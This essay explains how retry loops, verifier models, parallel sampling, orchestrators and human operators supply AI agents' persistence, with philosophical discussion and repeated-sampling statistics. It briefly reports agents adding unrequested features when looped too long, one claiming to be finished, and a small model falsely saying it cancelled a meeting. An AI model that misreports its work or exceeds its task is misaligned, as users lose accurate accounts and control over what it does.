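# AI tenacity supplied by scaffolds, retry loops and human operators

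## What does it mean for tenacity to come from outside the model?

A language model is a trained network that turns an input text into an output text. Software companies build chatbots, coding assistants and other agents on top of these models. An agent working on a long task will run into failures, such as a test that does not pass, a missing file or a web page that does not load. Some agents then stop and hand the problem back, while others carry on. Tenacity here means continuing to work towards an outcome despite failures and obstacles, by trying again and by changing methods.

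An agent's tenacity often comes at least partly from outside the model. A one-line program or a person at a keyboard can restart the model each time it stops, and anyone who sees only the finished work will have trouble telling what kept the agent going.

The *model* is the trained network alone. The *scaffold*, which many programmers call a harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and determines when it runs. The *system* is the model, its scaffold and the people who operate it.

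### One call and one session

A model runs only when a program calls it. The program sends text, and the model produces an output piece by piece, then stops. Between calls the model does nothing, and it keeps nothing from earlier calls except what the program includes in the next input. That input has a maximum length, called the context window.

Even at the level of a single response, the surrounding software determines whether work continues after the model stops. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains in *Handling stop reasons* that every successful response includes a field recording why the output ended. The model may have finished its answer, asked for a tool, reached a length limit or declined the request. A companion page, *Stop reasons and fallback*, lists what the calling program should do in each case. If the model asked for a tool, the program should run it and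 send back the result. If the output reached its limit, the program can raise the limit or have the model continue. If the model refused, the page advises reading the details and retrying on a fallback model.

A coding agent's work consists largely of such exchanges. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a small date-conversion program that fails two of its twelve tests. The scaffold passes the request to the model, which outputs a tool call to read the file. The scaffold reads the file and runs the model again with the contents added. The model then outputs tool calls to edit the file and run the tests, and the scaffold carries them out. One of the two tests now passes and the other still fails. A more persistent model would try another edit, but this one writes that the remaining failure seems to involve leap years, that it could not resolve it, and that the developer may want to take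 a look. This reply contains no tool call, so the scaffold has nothing to run and the session ends.

In the session just described, the model's output decided whether another call took place. A rule or a person can also decide this, and "decide" need not imply any deliberation. In *The Coming Loop* (2026), the programmer Armin Ronacher calls this cycle of tool calls and results the agent loop, and distinguishes it from a second loop that runs outside it, at the level of the harness. The agent loop ends when the model reports that it is done. In the second loop, the harness determines whether to stop there or to continue the session, open a new one or pass the task to another machine.

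The agent loop is itself scaffold software. A model can request a second edit, but a program has to make the edit and call the model again. Calling a *model* tenacious can therefore only mean that, when its input shows a failure, it tends to output another attempt rather than a closing message. The date-program model lacks that tendency, but there are at least four ways to get the work finished without changing the model.

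### A program that starts the model again

A retry loop is a program that restarts a model on the same task until a stop condition is met. The best-known example fits on one line. Geoffrey Huntley, a software engineer, described it in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, a post that takes its name from a hapless boy in *The Simpsons*:

`while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done`

The words `while :` tell the computer to repeat the commands that follow forever. Those commands feed a file of instructions, `PROMPT.md`, to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When the agent finishes, for whatever reason, the loop runs it again. *A Brief History of Ralph* (2026), Dex Horthy's first-hand account of how the technique spread, dates Huntley's post to July 2025 and reproduces a version of the line that uses a different agent, Amp. The loop does not depend on a particular model, and Huntley's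 only requirement is a tool that does not cap usage.

If the date program is put into this loop, the first session ends as before, with one test still failing and an apology. The loop then starts a second session, which has no record of the apology. It reads the instructions, runs the tests, finds one failure and tries to fix it. If that session also ends with the test failing, the loop starts a third. The loop has persisted through failure and none of the sessions has, though "persisted" may be the wrong word for a line of code that does not even check whether the tests passed.

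The line as written has no stop condition, so it would go on calling the model after all twelve tests had passed. In practice somebody stops it, or the money runs out. A system's attempt budget is the number of attempts it can make before money, time or detection stops it. Horthy left one such loop to tidy up a body of web code, checked it after six hours, found that the agent claimed to have finished, and switched it off. He also repeats Huntley's warning about "overbaking", in which a loop that runs too long starts to add things nobody asked for, such as support for post-quantum cryptography.

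Each session starts with no memory of the last one, so Huntley keeps the memory in files. In each session, the model reads the specifications and a running to-do list, picks the item that seems most important, does it, runs the relevant tests and updates the list. The tests provide what Huntley calls backpressure by rejecting bad code before later sessions can build on it. The model also writes down why each test exists, because later sessions will not have that reasoning in their input. The context window in Huntley's set-up holds about 170,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and he wants only one item per session because he finds that results get worse as the window fills up.

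Horthy thinks the whole point is to work in these small, separate portions, not to "run forever". The official Ralph plugin that Anthropic released in December 2025 works differently. Wojcik (2026), in *I mostly stopped using Ralph*, says it blocks the agent's exit and sends the same prompt again within the same session, so the record of earlier attempts, including bad decisions, builds up in the input. Both designs keep the work going when the model would have stopped, but they differ in what information about the last attempt is passed to the next. Wojcik thinks the plugin's approach does harm.

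Huntley's loop made the model keep trying, but much of the change in approach came from Huntley himself. He used the loop for three months to build a programming language called Cursed (Willison, *I ran Claude in a loop for three months*). He describes watching the output for patterns of bad behaviour, rewording the instructions when he found one, and repeatedly throwing out the to-do list. Some mornings he woke to code that no longer compiled, and had to choose between wiping the recent changes and writing new prompts to rescue them. He calls the technique "deterministically bad in an undeterministic world", by which he seems to mean that its failures recur predictably enough for a person to correct them.

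### A second model that checks

Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes `/goal`, a Claude Code command that builds a stop condition into the loop. The user types a condition, such as that all tests for the date program pass, and Claude starts work at once. After each turn, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to a second model, by default Haiku, a small, fast model. This second model is the verifier, the general name for whatever judges whether an attempt has succeeded. A test suite or a person can also be the verifier. The model returns one of three verdicts with a short reason. "Met" ends the loop. "Not yet met" starts another turn, and Claude receives the reason as guidance. "Impossible" ends the loop and records a failure.

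The model that gave up on leap years would now get another turn, with a note that one test still fails. If it gives up again, the evaluator will send it back again. *Loop engineering*, the Claude Code team's guide to such methods at Anthropic, says the command is meant to keep the working model from deciding for itself what is good enough and ending the loop early. The evaluator also decides whether the task is impossible, so the decisions to continue and to give up are both made outside the working model.

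The evaluator cannot run commands or open files and judges only by what appears in the conversation, so Anthropic advises users to choose conditions that Claude's output can demonstrate, such as a test result. Users can also add a limit, such as twenty turns. The loop stops if Claude responds to the evaluator for several turns in a row without using a tool, and it clears the goal after errors that only the user can fix, such as an exhausted credit balance. If the server is overloaded or the connection drops, the software retries automatically up to three times and then pauses. The command does not expand Claude's permissions. In manual permission mode, Claude still asks before any action that the settings do not already allow.

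`/goal` is one of several kinds of loop. The Claude Code team defines a loop as an agent repeating cycles of work until a stop condition is met, and Anthropic sorts loops by what starts and stops them:

| Type of loop | What starts the work | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-based | A prompt from the user | Claude judges the task complete or needs more context |
| Goal-based (`/goal`) | A prompt that sets a condition | The evaluator finds the condition met, or the turns run out |
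| Time-based | A set interval | The user cancels it, or the work completes |
| Proactive | An event or a schedule, with nobody present | Each task ends at its goal; the routine runs until somebody turns it off |

In a turn-based loop, the working model decides when to stop. According to Anthropic, a time-based loop stops when the user stops it or when Claude, the working model, decides that the work is done. In a goal-based loop, the evaluator makes that decision instead.

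### Many attempts at once

A retry loop runs attempts one after another, but best-of-*n* sampling can run them at the same time. A program draws *n* separate attempts from the model and keeps the one that a verifier ranks highest. For the date program, the developer might open ten sessions on ten copies of the code, run the twelve tests on each result, and keep the copy that passes the most. If nine sessions give up on leap years and one happens to get them right, the developer still sees a repaired program.

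None of the ten sessions continued after a failure, and none learned from the others. Whoever set *n* to ten decided to keep trying before the first attempt began, so if this is tenacity, it is an unusual kind. Anthropic's guide includes a similar approach, in which a prompt has agents explore three solutions to a bug in parallel, each in its own copy of the code, and a judge reviews them.

### An orchestrator that reassigns the work

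An orchestrator is a program or model that divides a task, assigns the parts to other model runs and reassigns the parts that fail. With the date program, it might assign one failing test to each of two runs. The first run succeeds, but the second reports that it is stuck on leap years and stops permanently. The orchestrator then continues the task by giving the problem to a third run, perhaps with a note on what the second run tried or an instruction to rewrite the function from scratch.

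Huntley's method already contains an orchestrator. He advises using the main session as a scheduler and leaving bulky work to subagents, which are separate model runs with their own context windows. One of his prompts allows up to 500 subagents to compare the existing code with the specifications and list what is missing. He permits only one for building and testing, because hundreds of runs testing at once would spoil the feedback.

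If the orchestrator is an ordinary program, a rule decides that work continues, but if it is a model, the decision comes from a model's output again, in a different run from the one that gave up. Both runs may even use the same trained network, with one copy told to fix a function and the other told to see the project through. In that case, "the model gave up" is true of the run that was fixing the function but not of the run overseeing the project.

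### A person who types "try again"

The oldest outside source of tenacity is a person, and it requires no extra software. The developer reads that the model could not resolve the leap-year problem and types "try again", and the model does. Here the developer decides to continue, acting as the operator, the term for the person who sets a system's task and may restart or redirect it.

People routinely kept models working by hand before there was a command for it. *Claude Code's /goal Command*, a newsletter item from Daily Dose of DS, describes users typing "keep going" every few minutes for an hour to get through a large migration, and identifies the human who has to press enter as the bottleneck. Anthropic calls the same arrangement a manual loop. A bare "keep going" could come from a script, and with `/goal` it more or less does. But an operator can also write "leave the parser alone and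 check how the program counts days in February", which changes what the model works on as well as restarting it. Huntley did both, on top of a loop that ran while he slept. These sources of tenacity combine easily, and most working systems use more than one.

### Why the location matters

The source of tenacity matters beyond engineering because some writers draw conclusions about danger from tenacity. Nate Soares, for example, counts an AI as wanting something if it tends to keep steering towards an outcome around whatever obstacles arise, and he and others fear systems that want things in this sense. This criterion is awkward to apply to the date program. The model that stopped at its first failure hardly shows the tendency. The model and `/goal` together show somewhat more of it, although the trained network is unchanged.

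Safety testing has the same problem. Developers and outside evaluators often report their results as facts about a named model, such as whether it can do something dangerous or whether it persists. Such a claim is a model-level claim if it is meant to hold in any system the model is later put into. But every test runs the model in a particular scaffold, with a particular number of attempts. A tester who gave the date-program model one session would record a failure, while a tester who allowed it twenty, and used a test suite to pick the best result, might well record a success. Both could report their results as facts about the model, and neither would have made a measurement error.

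## What is tenacity made of, and where can it sit?

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James distinguished purposive behaviour from mere movement by comparing Romeo with iron filings. Filings near a magnet fly straight to it, and Romeo goes straight to Juliet if nothing is in his way. But if a card covers the magnet, the filings press against the card for as long as the magnet stays there, while Romeo, blocked by a wall, looks for a way over it. James concluded that the filings have a fixed path and reach the magnet only if nothing blocks it, whereas Romeo has a fixed end and can change his path as often as he needs to.

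Tenacity takes more than not stopping. Iron filings drawn to a magnet never stop pressing toward it, whereas Romeo, pursuing Juliet, has to stop to sleep, but the filings can't try a second route when the first is blocked.

Teleology is the explanation of things by the ends they serve. In "Teleology Revisited" (1977), the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel gave persistence and plasticity as the marks of a goal-directed system. Babcock and McShea borrow both terms in *An externalist teleology* (2021). They define persistence as the tendency to return to a course after a disturbance, and plasticity as the tendency to find a course from many different starting points. One of their examples is a homing torpedo, which turns back towards the sound of the target ship if a strong current drags it off course, and can find the ship from any release point within range of that sound.

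The filings meet these criteria fairly well. A filing pushed aside comes back, and filings scattered anywhere near the magnet reach it. They fail only James's test, in which something blocks the direct route. A coding agent whose code fails a test is usually in that situation, because the obstacle remains until the agent does something different.

### Five parts

Romeo himself wants Juliet, climbs the wall to reach her, and would be the one to give up. In a software agent, different components can do these jobs, so it helps to divide tenacity into more parts than James or Nagel did.

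Trying again means making another attempt after a failure, whether or not anything about the attempt changes. Holding the goal means that later attempts still have the same aim as the first. Changing the means is taking another route when one is blocked, as Romeo does at the wall. Learning from failure requires that what went wrong last time affects the next attempt, since a new route can be different without being better chosen. Something also has to judge when the task is done or hopeless. Shakespeare's Romeo misjudges this when he takes Juliet for dead, though she is only drugged, and kills himself.

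A component outside the model can supply at least some of each part:

| Part of tenacity | What can supply it from outside | What is left for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Trying again | A retry loop, or an operator who types "try again" | Producing some attempt each time it runs |
| Holding the goal | A prompt file that the program sends at the start of every session | Letting the goal affect its choices |
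| Changing the means | Sampling that makes attempts differ, or an orchestrator that assigns another approach | Having a workable alternative among its likely outputs |
| Learning from failure | Notes on disk, such as a list of what earlier sessions tried | Writing notes worth reading, and using them |
| Judging when the task is done or hopeless | A verifier, such as a test suite or a second model | Very little if the task has a good test, and a great deal if it has none |

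Almost all of the retrying, and some of the judging, can happen outside the model. But a test suite can only establish that the work is finished. A program that fails its tests for the fiftieth time may be beyond repair or one edit away from working, and a turn limit stops the loop without determining which.

*Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that a prompt file is enough to hold the goal, even though it gives the model the same words at the start of every session. Perrier and Bennett examine what an agent needs to keep a stable identity, which they take to include its name, role, goals and constraints. The scaffold has to bring all of these back for each call, through the context window, a memory store, retrieved documents or software settings. They count an ingredient as active only if it can affect the next output,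 so a privacy rule that sits in a database and never reaches the input is not active.

They then separate two conditions that an evaluator could easily confuse. Over a stretch of several steps, "occurrence" holds if each ingredient is active at some step, and "co-instantiation" holds if all of them are active at the same step. Co-instantiation implies occurrence, but not the reverse. In Perrier and Bennett's example, an agent has its name active at one step, its role at the next and its constraint at the third. It can pass a separate check on each without ever acting under all three at once.

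Suppose the developer of the date program wants all twelve tests to pass and forbids any change to the tests. If the prohibition is no longer in the input when the model chooses its next edit, the agent still has its goal but not the condition that made the goal worth reaching. Adding a retrieval system may not help. Perrier and Bennett expect retrieval to bring in competing fragments as well as the right ones. Their result is logical, so it establishes that this failure can happen but not how often.

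### After a failed call

Learning from failure and changing the means should support each other. Scaffolds usually add a failed tool call and its error message to the model's input, on the assumption that a model that has seen what went wrong will do something else. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested this assumption on six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), and found the opposite.

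Gumaan froze the agent's work at single decision points. Each consisted of a task, the steps that had succeeded so far, a call that would fail, and the error that the call would produce. He then compared the probability of the model writing that exact call before and after the scaffold recorded the failure. He calls the difference the corrective gain:

*G* = log *p*(call, before the record) − log *p*(call, after the record)

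A positive *G* means that the record made a repeat less likely, as intended, and a negative *G* means that it made a repeat more likely. The failing calls were slightly altered versions of correct ones, with a missing argument or a date in the wrong format, for example, so all six models faced identical items. If Gumaan had let each model make its own mistakes, the larger models would have made fewer and harder ones, and he could not have compared the models by size.

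*G* was negative for every model Gumaan tested, both in a simulated office with twelve tools and, for three of the models, in the repair of short Python programs. The office average was −17.38 nats (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm), or about one nat per token of the call, which multiplies the odds of each token by about 2.8. Among four candidate calls, one of them correct, the probability of choosing the one that had just failed rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Under greedy decoding, in which the program always takes the most likely next token, no model would have written the failing call before the record was added. Afterwards, the models would have repeated it exactly on an average of 19% of items, with the two smallest doing so on more than 40% and two others never doing so.

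To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that gave no verdict on the call. Most of the effect remained. The presence of the call's text in the input accounted for 83% of the effect, apparently because models tend to copy text in their input. Rewording the error message made no measurable difference, even when the new version included a hint towards the right call. Quoting the failed call in the message made a repeat more likely, and recording the same failure twice made it more likely still. A standing instruction not to repeat failed calls had no clear effect on the probability of a repeat. Replacing the call's text with a short description of the failure removed 76% of the effect. A note that the first attempt had failed, with no diagnosis, worked at least as well.

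This is why Gumaan blames the harness. In the program-repair tests, the interpreter's error message pushed the models slightly away from the faulty code, so they were not simply unable to read error messages. But the scaffold had added something to the same input that pushed them much more strongly to repeat that code.

Gumaan's claim that the harm is "a property of the harness and not of the model" goes further than his evidence. The tendency to copy lies in the trained network, and within each family of models the larger one copied less, which a fault in the scaffold alone would not explain. The harm requires both a scaffold that supplies the text and a network that copies it, although the scaffold is easier to change. The study also does not establish that large models behave this way. A line through the six results reaches zero at 37.6 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at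 a time moves that point to anywhere from 20 to 79 billion, and Gumaan reports the figure mainly to warn against relying on it.

In a second experiment, he let one model with half a billion parameters act freely on 24 office tasks, with up to six steps for each and greedy decoding throughout. Six versions of the scaffold differed only in how they handled a failed call:

| What the scaffold did after a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeated an earlier failure |
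|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error message (the usual method) | 42% | 31% |
| Kept both, with an instruction not to repeat | 58% | 24% |
| Put a description in place of the call | 33% | 16% |
| Deleted the failed step | 33% | 80% |
| Kept both, but blocked the exact text of the failed call | 42% | 8% |
| Used a description and blocked the text | 33% | 7% |

Deleting the failure led to by far the most repetition, because the model received the same input as before, and under greedy decoding the same input always produces the same output. Like James's filings, the agent keeps trying but has no other part of tenacity. Huntley's loop also starts each session without a record of the last one, but it usually avoids this repetition because the previous session has changed the files. Any randomness in the sampling makes the sessions differ further. Wojcik complains that the Ralph plugin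 lets old attempts pile up in the input and do harm. This fits Gumaan's first experiment, though only small models have shown the effect there.

Blocking the text of a failed call forces the model to try something different. Repeats fell from 31% to 8%, but the agent solved the same number of tasks. One pair of runs suggests why. With the usual scaffold, the model made a faulty call to write a file and then repeated it four times. With the block in place, it made the same faulty call with scraps of the error message added as an extra argument. The scaffold could ensure that the next call was different, but only the model could supply a better one, and this model often couldn't. About 18% of its actions were prose rather than calls, such as a false claim that it had cancelled a meeting.

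By contrast, the instruction not to repeat raised the share of tasks solved by 17 percentage points (95% interval 4 to 33) without clearly reducing repetition. Gumaan declines to say why. The test had only 24 tasks, so the gain amounts to four more tasks solved.

So the five parts are separable, at least in one small model, since a scaffold can reduce repetition without improving the outcome. They also interfere with each other. A record of failure that contains the failed call word for word can hinder the change of means it should guide. Gumaan advises that the scaffold always change the model's input after a failure, but with something other than the text of the failed action. For notes on disk, this would favour an entry such as "the leap-year rule for century years is wrong" over a copy of the faulty code.

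### Temperature and a goal that has no effect

Callers can usually set a model's sampling temperature, which controls how often it picks something other than the most likely next token. Greedy decoding is the zero end of this scale. A higher temperature makes attempts more varied, so raising it is an easy way to supply a change of means from outside the model.

*Does This Action Still Explain the Task?* (Qiu, Mower and colleagues, 2026) measured how temperature relates to repetition in agents using LLaDA and iLLaDA. These are two 8-billion-parameter diffusion language models, which fill in masked text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The agents worked through household chores, science tasks, a grid world and text adventures, with at most 30 steps per episode. Six identical actions in a row counted as five retries, and alternating between two actions four times counted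 as three. Lower temperature went with more retries in 21 of 24 comparisons. That consistency is striking because the temperatures were only 0.1 apart, but two diffusion models provide weak evidence about the models behind most coding agents. Less repetition did not guarantee better work. In one household setting, a different way of selecting actions reduced both retries and the success rate.

The same study has a more worrying result about holding the goal. Qiu and colleagues took 208 moments at which an agent was repeating a failed action, replaced the task description with ten others, and checked whether the model's preference between that action and an alternative reversed. It did so in only 6.6% of cases for LLaDA, compared with 44.4% for Qwen2.5-7B, a conventional left-to-right model. Qwen had picked the alternative actions to suit the original tasks, which probably inflated its figure,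 but LLaDA's is remarkably low even without the comparison. Perrier and Bennett worry about goals that fail to reach the input, but LLaDA's task description was in the input the whole time and had little effect on which action the model preferred, a problem that a prompt file cannot fix.

A better scaffold can repair some of it. Qiu and colleagues suppose that the model multiplies the proper probability of an action by a factor that depends on the situation and the action but not on the task. An action already in the recent record gets a large boost, whatever the goal. If so, the boost cancels when the model instead infers the task from a candidate action. Their program therefore samples 20 candidate actions, hides the task description, and favours the candidates from which the model can best reconstruct it. Compared with taking the model's first valid action, this raised the average success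 rate in 13 of 16 settings. In LLaDA's best case, success on household tasks rose from 8.7% to 16.2%. The network was unchanged, so it evidently contained some information about how actions relate to goals that its ordinary output hardly used.

### Can a trait depend on outside support?

Babcock and McShea hold that nothing with a goal gets its guidance from inside. They would therefore reject the reasoning that if a model needs a loop to keep going, a test suite to correct it and special sampling to make it attend to its task, the tenacity belongs entirely to that apparatus.

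Babcock and McShea argue that a goal-directed thing is directed by a larger physical structure around it, which they call a field. They trace the opposite view to Aristotle, who thought that natural things have a source of change within themselves, while artifacts such as beds and coats get theirs from a craftsman. Babcock and McShea want to drop the first model and extend the second to natural things. A bacterium, for example, follows a chemical gradient to food. A young sunflower turns with the sun during the day, but in a greenhouse with a fixed lamp it stops moving from east to west. The plant's genes and growing tissues do the turning, but they contain no information about where the sun is. Babcock and McShea call this inner machinery "mechanism" and reserve "guidance" for whatever has access to information about the goal.

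The date program fits this picture quite well. The twelve tests carry information about where the goal lies, much as the ship's sound does for the torpedo, and the model supplies the mechanism. Babcock and McShea count the torpedo as the goal-directed thing, even though its guidance comes from the ship. By the same reasoning, an agent could be goal-directed even if all its corrections come from a test suite. The fact that the agent is a machine need not matter either. *Teleology and function in non-living nature* (2023) starts from the same field theory to challenge the assumption that only living things have goals.

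Genes and intentions are hard cases for Babcock and McShea's account. An embryo develops in an orderly way without any obvious outside guide. Babcock and McShea answer that chemical gradients direct its cells, and that the gradients are larger than the cells and therefore external to them. Similarly, they say the wish to buy bread surrounds conscious thought as an electric field surrounds a charged particle, and draws the mind back to the bakery whenever it wanders. But the gradients are inside the embryo, and the wish is inside the shopper. They anticipate this objection and appeal to larger influences outside the individual, citing natural selection for the embryo, and advertisements, bakery smells and social pressure for the shopper.

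I do not think the move to natural selection works — and their own account of guidance is the reason.

Guidance, as they define it, needs access to information about the goal, and persistence means correcting disturbances as they happen. Natural selection explains how embryos came to have such gradients, but it does not correct a stray cell. The mechanism that does is inside the embryo. If "external" only means external to something smaller, the thesis becomes very hard to refute and no longer helps decide whether the credit belongs to an organism or its surroundings. In a later paper, *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (2024), McShea and Babcock themselves list the choice between internal and external processes among the dichotomies that have distorted the debate.

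What explains an agent's tenacity depends on which cases are compared. In Babcock and McShea's example, the sound explains why the torpedo goes to one ship and not another. But a brick within range of the same sound would sink, and the torpedo's electronics explain that difference. Babcock and McShea accept something like this for genes, which mainly determine whether an embryo becomes a monkey or a bat. Similarly, if a model finishes the date program with a loop and fails without it, the loop made the difference, whereas if two models run in the same loop and only one finishes, the difference is due to the model.

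Heath and Anderson (2009), in *Procrastination and the Extended Will*, compare human willpower to arithmetic. Most people know how to do long multiplication but cannot multiply 43 by 87 in their heads, because they lose track of the partial products. With pencil and paper they manage easily, and Heath and Anderson would count the paper as part of the system that does the calculating. They think the will works in the same way, so that a self-controlled person is mostly someone whose life seldom calls for great willpower.

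Heath and Anderson's test case is procrastination, which they define as putting off an unpleasant action while knowing that the delay will make things worse and having reason to expect regret. People can fight it with purely mental tricks, such as splitting a book into daily targets of three pages, but Heath and Anderson find that there are rather few of these. The environment offers many more. A runner can leave her shoes in front of the coffee maker, and a writer can work where there is no internet connection. Other people help too, through deadlines, teamwork and what the paper calls a "license to nag", by which couples authorise each other to complain about lapses. The second model in `/goal`, which sends the first one back to work with a reason, serves a somewhat similar function.

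Heath and Anderson's best evidence comes from students. First- and second-year college students procrastinate much more than the general public, but this is a poor guide to their work habits in other settings, which would be odd if procrastination were a fixed character trait. Heath and Anderson's explanation is that the students have just lost supports such as a regular place to study and parents who check on them. They conclude that self-discipline belongs to people "as they are in particular contexts", with the right supports in place.

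A critic can reply that needing a support does not make it part of oneself. A man who stays sober because his prison has no alcohol has not become temperate. The runner seems different because she put the shoes there herself, so her own will supplied the support. But Heath and Anderson cannot rely on that difference, because they insist that many of the most effective supports are ones people did not choose for themselves. They mention the early closing of British pubs and the television stations that used to go off the air around midnight, which made it easier to go to bed. If closing time can be part of a drinker's will, it is hard to see why the prison cannot be part of the prisoner's. They offer no rule for where the will ends, though they acknowledge that individual differences matter and that their argument could seem to license paternalism.

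The student evidence suggests that self-discipline may not survive a change of setting, but it doesn't establish that the old bedroom desk was part of the student. Only the first conclusion carries over to language models, which don't choose their loops and so have even less claim to them than the runner has to her shoes. The date-program model finishes its work under `/goal` and hands the problem back without it. Calling the model tenacious is accurate only if we also name its support, which is a loop that restarts it, a file that restates the task and a test suite that rejects bad work. If someone moves the model to another scaffold, it keeps only what the right-hand column of the first table leaves to the model.

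## How far does repetition alone carry a weak model?

The easiest thing a scaffold can add to a model is another attempt. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the next, simple arithmetic gives the benefit of adding more.

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* each time it tries. It fails one attempt with probability 1 − *p*, and it fails *n* attempts in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is whatever is left:

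P(at least one success in *n* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one session in ten gets the leap years right, a developer who opens ten sessions on the date program has a 65% chance of a repair. If only one session in a hundred does, ten sessions give a little under 10%, 100 give 63% and 300 give 95%. (As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance takes about 3/*p* attempts.)

Pass@*k* is the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. Evaluators usually estimate it by running more than *k* attempts and calculating how often a random selection of *k* would include a success. For *C* successes in *N* attempts, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the estimate as one minus the share of possible selections of *k* that contain only failures. With one success in ten attempts, half of the selections of five include it, so the pass@5 estimate is 50%.

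### Two sets of tasks with the same average

Testers mostly work with an average over many tasks, and the formula goes wrong if *p* is an average. Compare a set in which every task has *p* = 1% with a set in which half the tasks have *p* = 2% and the other half have *p* = 0:

| Attempts per task | Solved if every task has *p* = 1% | Solved if half have 2% and half have 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
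| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 300 | 95% | 49.9% |

The two sets have the same success rate after one attempt and almost the same rate after ten. After that the curves separate. No number of attempts solves a task with *p* = 0, so the mixed set never gets past 50%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves the general rule that if *p* varies, the chance of at least one success is never higher than the formula gives for the average *p*, and is normally lower.

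Real tasks do vary this much. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, four current models made eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. In one setting, Anthropic's Opus passed six tasks on every attempt, eight on none, and eleven on some. Its estimated chance of passing a task on both of two attempts was 32.7%. If all 25 tasks had been equally hard, that would imply a *p* of 57% per attempt, and Opus would have failed all eight attempts on about one task in a thousand, rather than on eight of 25.

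This affects how a system should divide its attempts among tasks. For example, it might have 100 attempts to split between a task with a 2% chance of success per attempt (*p* = 2%) and a hopeless one. An even split solves the possible task 64% of the time, while giving it all 100 attempts solves it 87% of the time. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) reports that tasks with lower pass rates also produce longer outputs, so hopeless tasks use more than their share of compute. Spreading attempts evenly is therefore wasteful, but a system can only find out which tasks are hopeless by failing at them for a while.

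### Ten thousand attempts

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues tested repetition by drawing up to 10,000 attempts per problem from models that were modest even at the time. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. Every attempt used the same prompt and had no access to the others, so the attempts differed only because of random sampling.

| Model | Problems | One attempt | Many attempts |
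|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite (real bug reports from software projects) | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests (competitive programming) | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) |
| Eight Pythia models | CodeContests | 0% | 0% (10,000) |

The best single-attempt system on SWE-bench Lite, which combined the stronger models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 43% of problems, well below what a weaker model achieved with repeated attempts. Repetition could also cost less. With the same scaffold, five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% for about $11, while single attempts with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

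Pythia-160M's 57% on MATH may be partly luck, because only the final answer counted and 10,000 guesses at a short answer will sometimes hit it. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers and found over 90% of it sound, but those answers came from a much larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on grade-school problems. CodeContests is harder to pass by guessing, and no Pythia model solved any of its problems. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code. Whatever the cause, repetition helps only when a model has some chance of succeeding on each attempt.

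Repetition also failed to help a later model in higher mathematics. For Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, a researcher ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten of the problems it had never solved, for a total of 132 attempts per problem. GPT-5 solved none of them. This result covers only one 2025 model, and later models may have a real chance at the same problems on their first attempt.

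The pattern also appears in the agents of 2026, with smaller numbers. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten models 280 chains of 20 consecutive programming requests, each building on the code from the previous one. Each model attempted each chain eight times. On average, a single attempt completed 51% of chains, and at least one of the eight attempts completed 71%. If every chain had the same 51% chance of completion on each independent attempt, eight attempts would have completed 99.7% of chains at least once, so a model that failed a chain once usually failed it on all eight attempts.

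Still, the 20-point gain was large enough to change the order of the models. GLM-5.3-Flash completed 51.1% of chains in one attempt and 77.5% in eight, while the strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 66.7% in one. Eight attempts by GLM-5.3-Flash would take about 5,900 model calls per chain, against 216 for a single attempt by Opus 5.5. Picking out the successful attempt would also require some kind of check. Cuadron and Gupta used hidden tests, which a developer would not have.

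### Why the average follows a power law

For a single task, each extra attempt multiplies the remaining chance of failure by 1 − *p*, so failure shrinks exponentially. Over a whole set of problems, Brown and colleagues often found that failure shrank much more slowly than this formula predicts. It roughly followed a power law, in which the failure rate is proportional to *n*⁻ᵇ, where *n* is the number of attempts and *b* is a constant. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in attempts cuts the failure rate by the same factor.

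In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed data on 128 MATH problems and found that failure on each individual problem fell exponentially with repeated attempts. The power law appears only in the average across problems, and it comes from the spread in their difficulty.

After *n* attempts, a model has solved nearly every task whose chance of success per attempt, *p*, is well above 1/*n* and hardly any whose *p* is well below it, so the unsolved tasks are roughly those with *p* below 1/*n*. Making ten times as many attempts lowers that threshold by a factor of ten, and the gain depends on how many tasks lie between the old and new thresholds. If the share of tasks with *p* below some small value *x* is proportional to *x*ᵇ, then the failure rate after *n* attempts is proportional to (1/*n*)ᵇ, which is the power law. Schaeffer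 and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, a set of tasks gives a power law if and only if it has such a tail of very hard tasks.

If the chance *p* of solving a task in one attempt is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks, the average failure rate after *n* attempts is exactly 1/(*n* + 1), or 10% after nine attempts and 1% after 99. If every task had the average *p* of 50% instead, nine attempts would leave only 0.2% unsolved. The difference comes from the few tasks with *p* near zero, which make up a larger share of the unsolved tasks as *n* grows.

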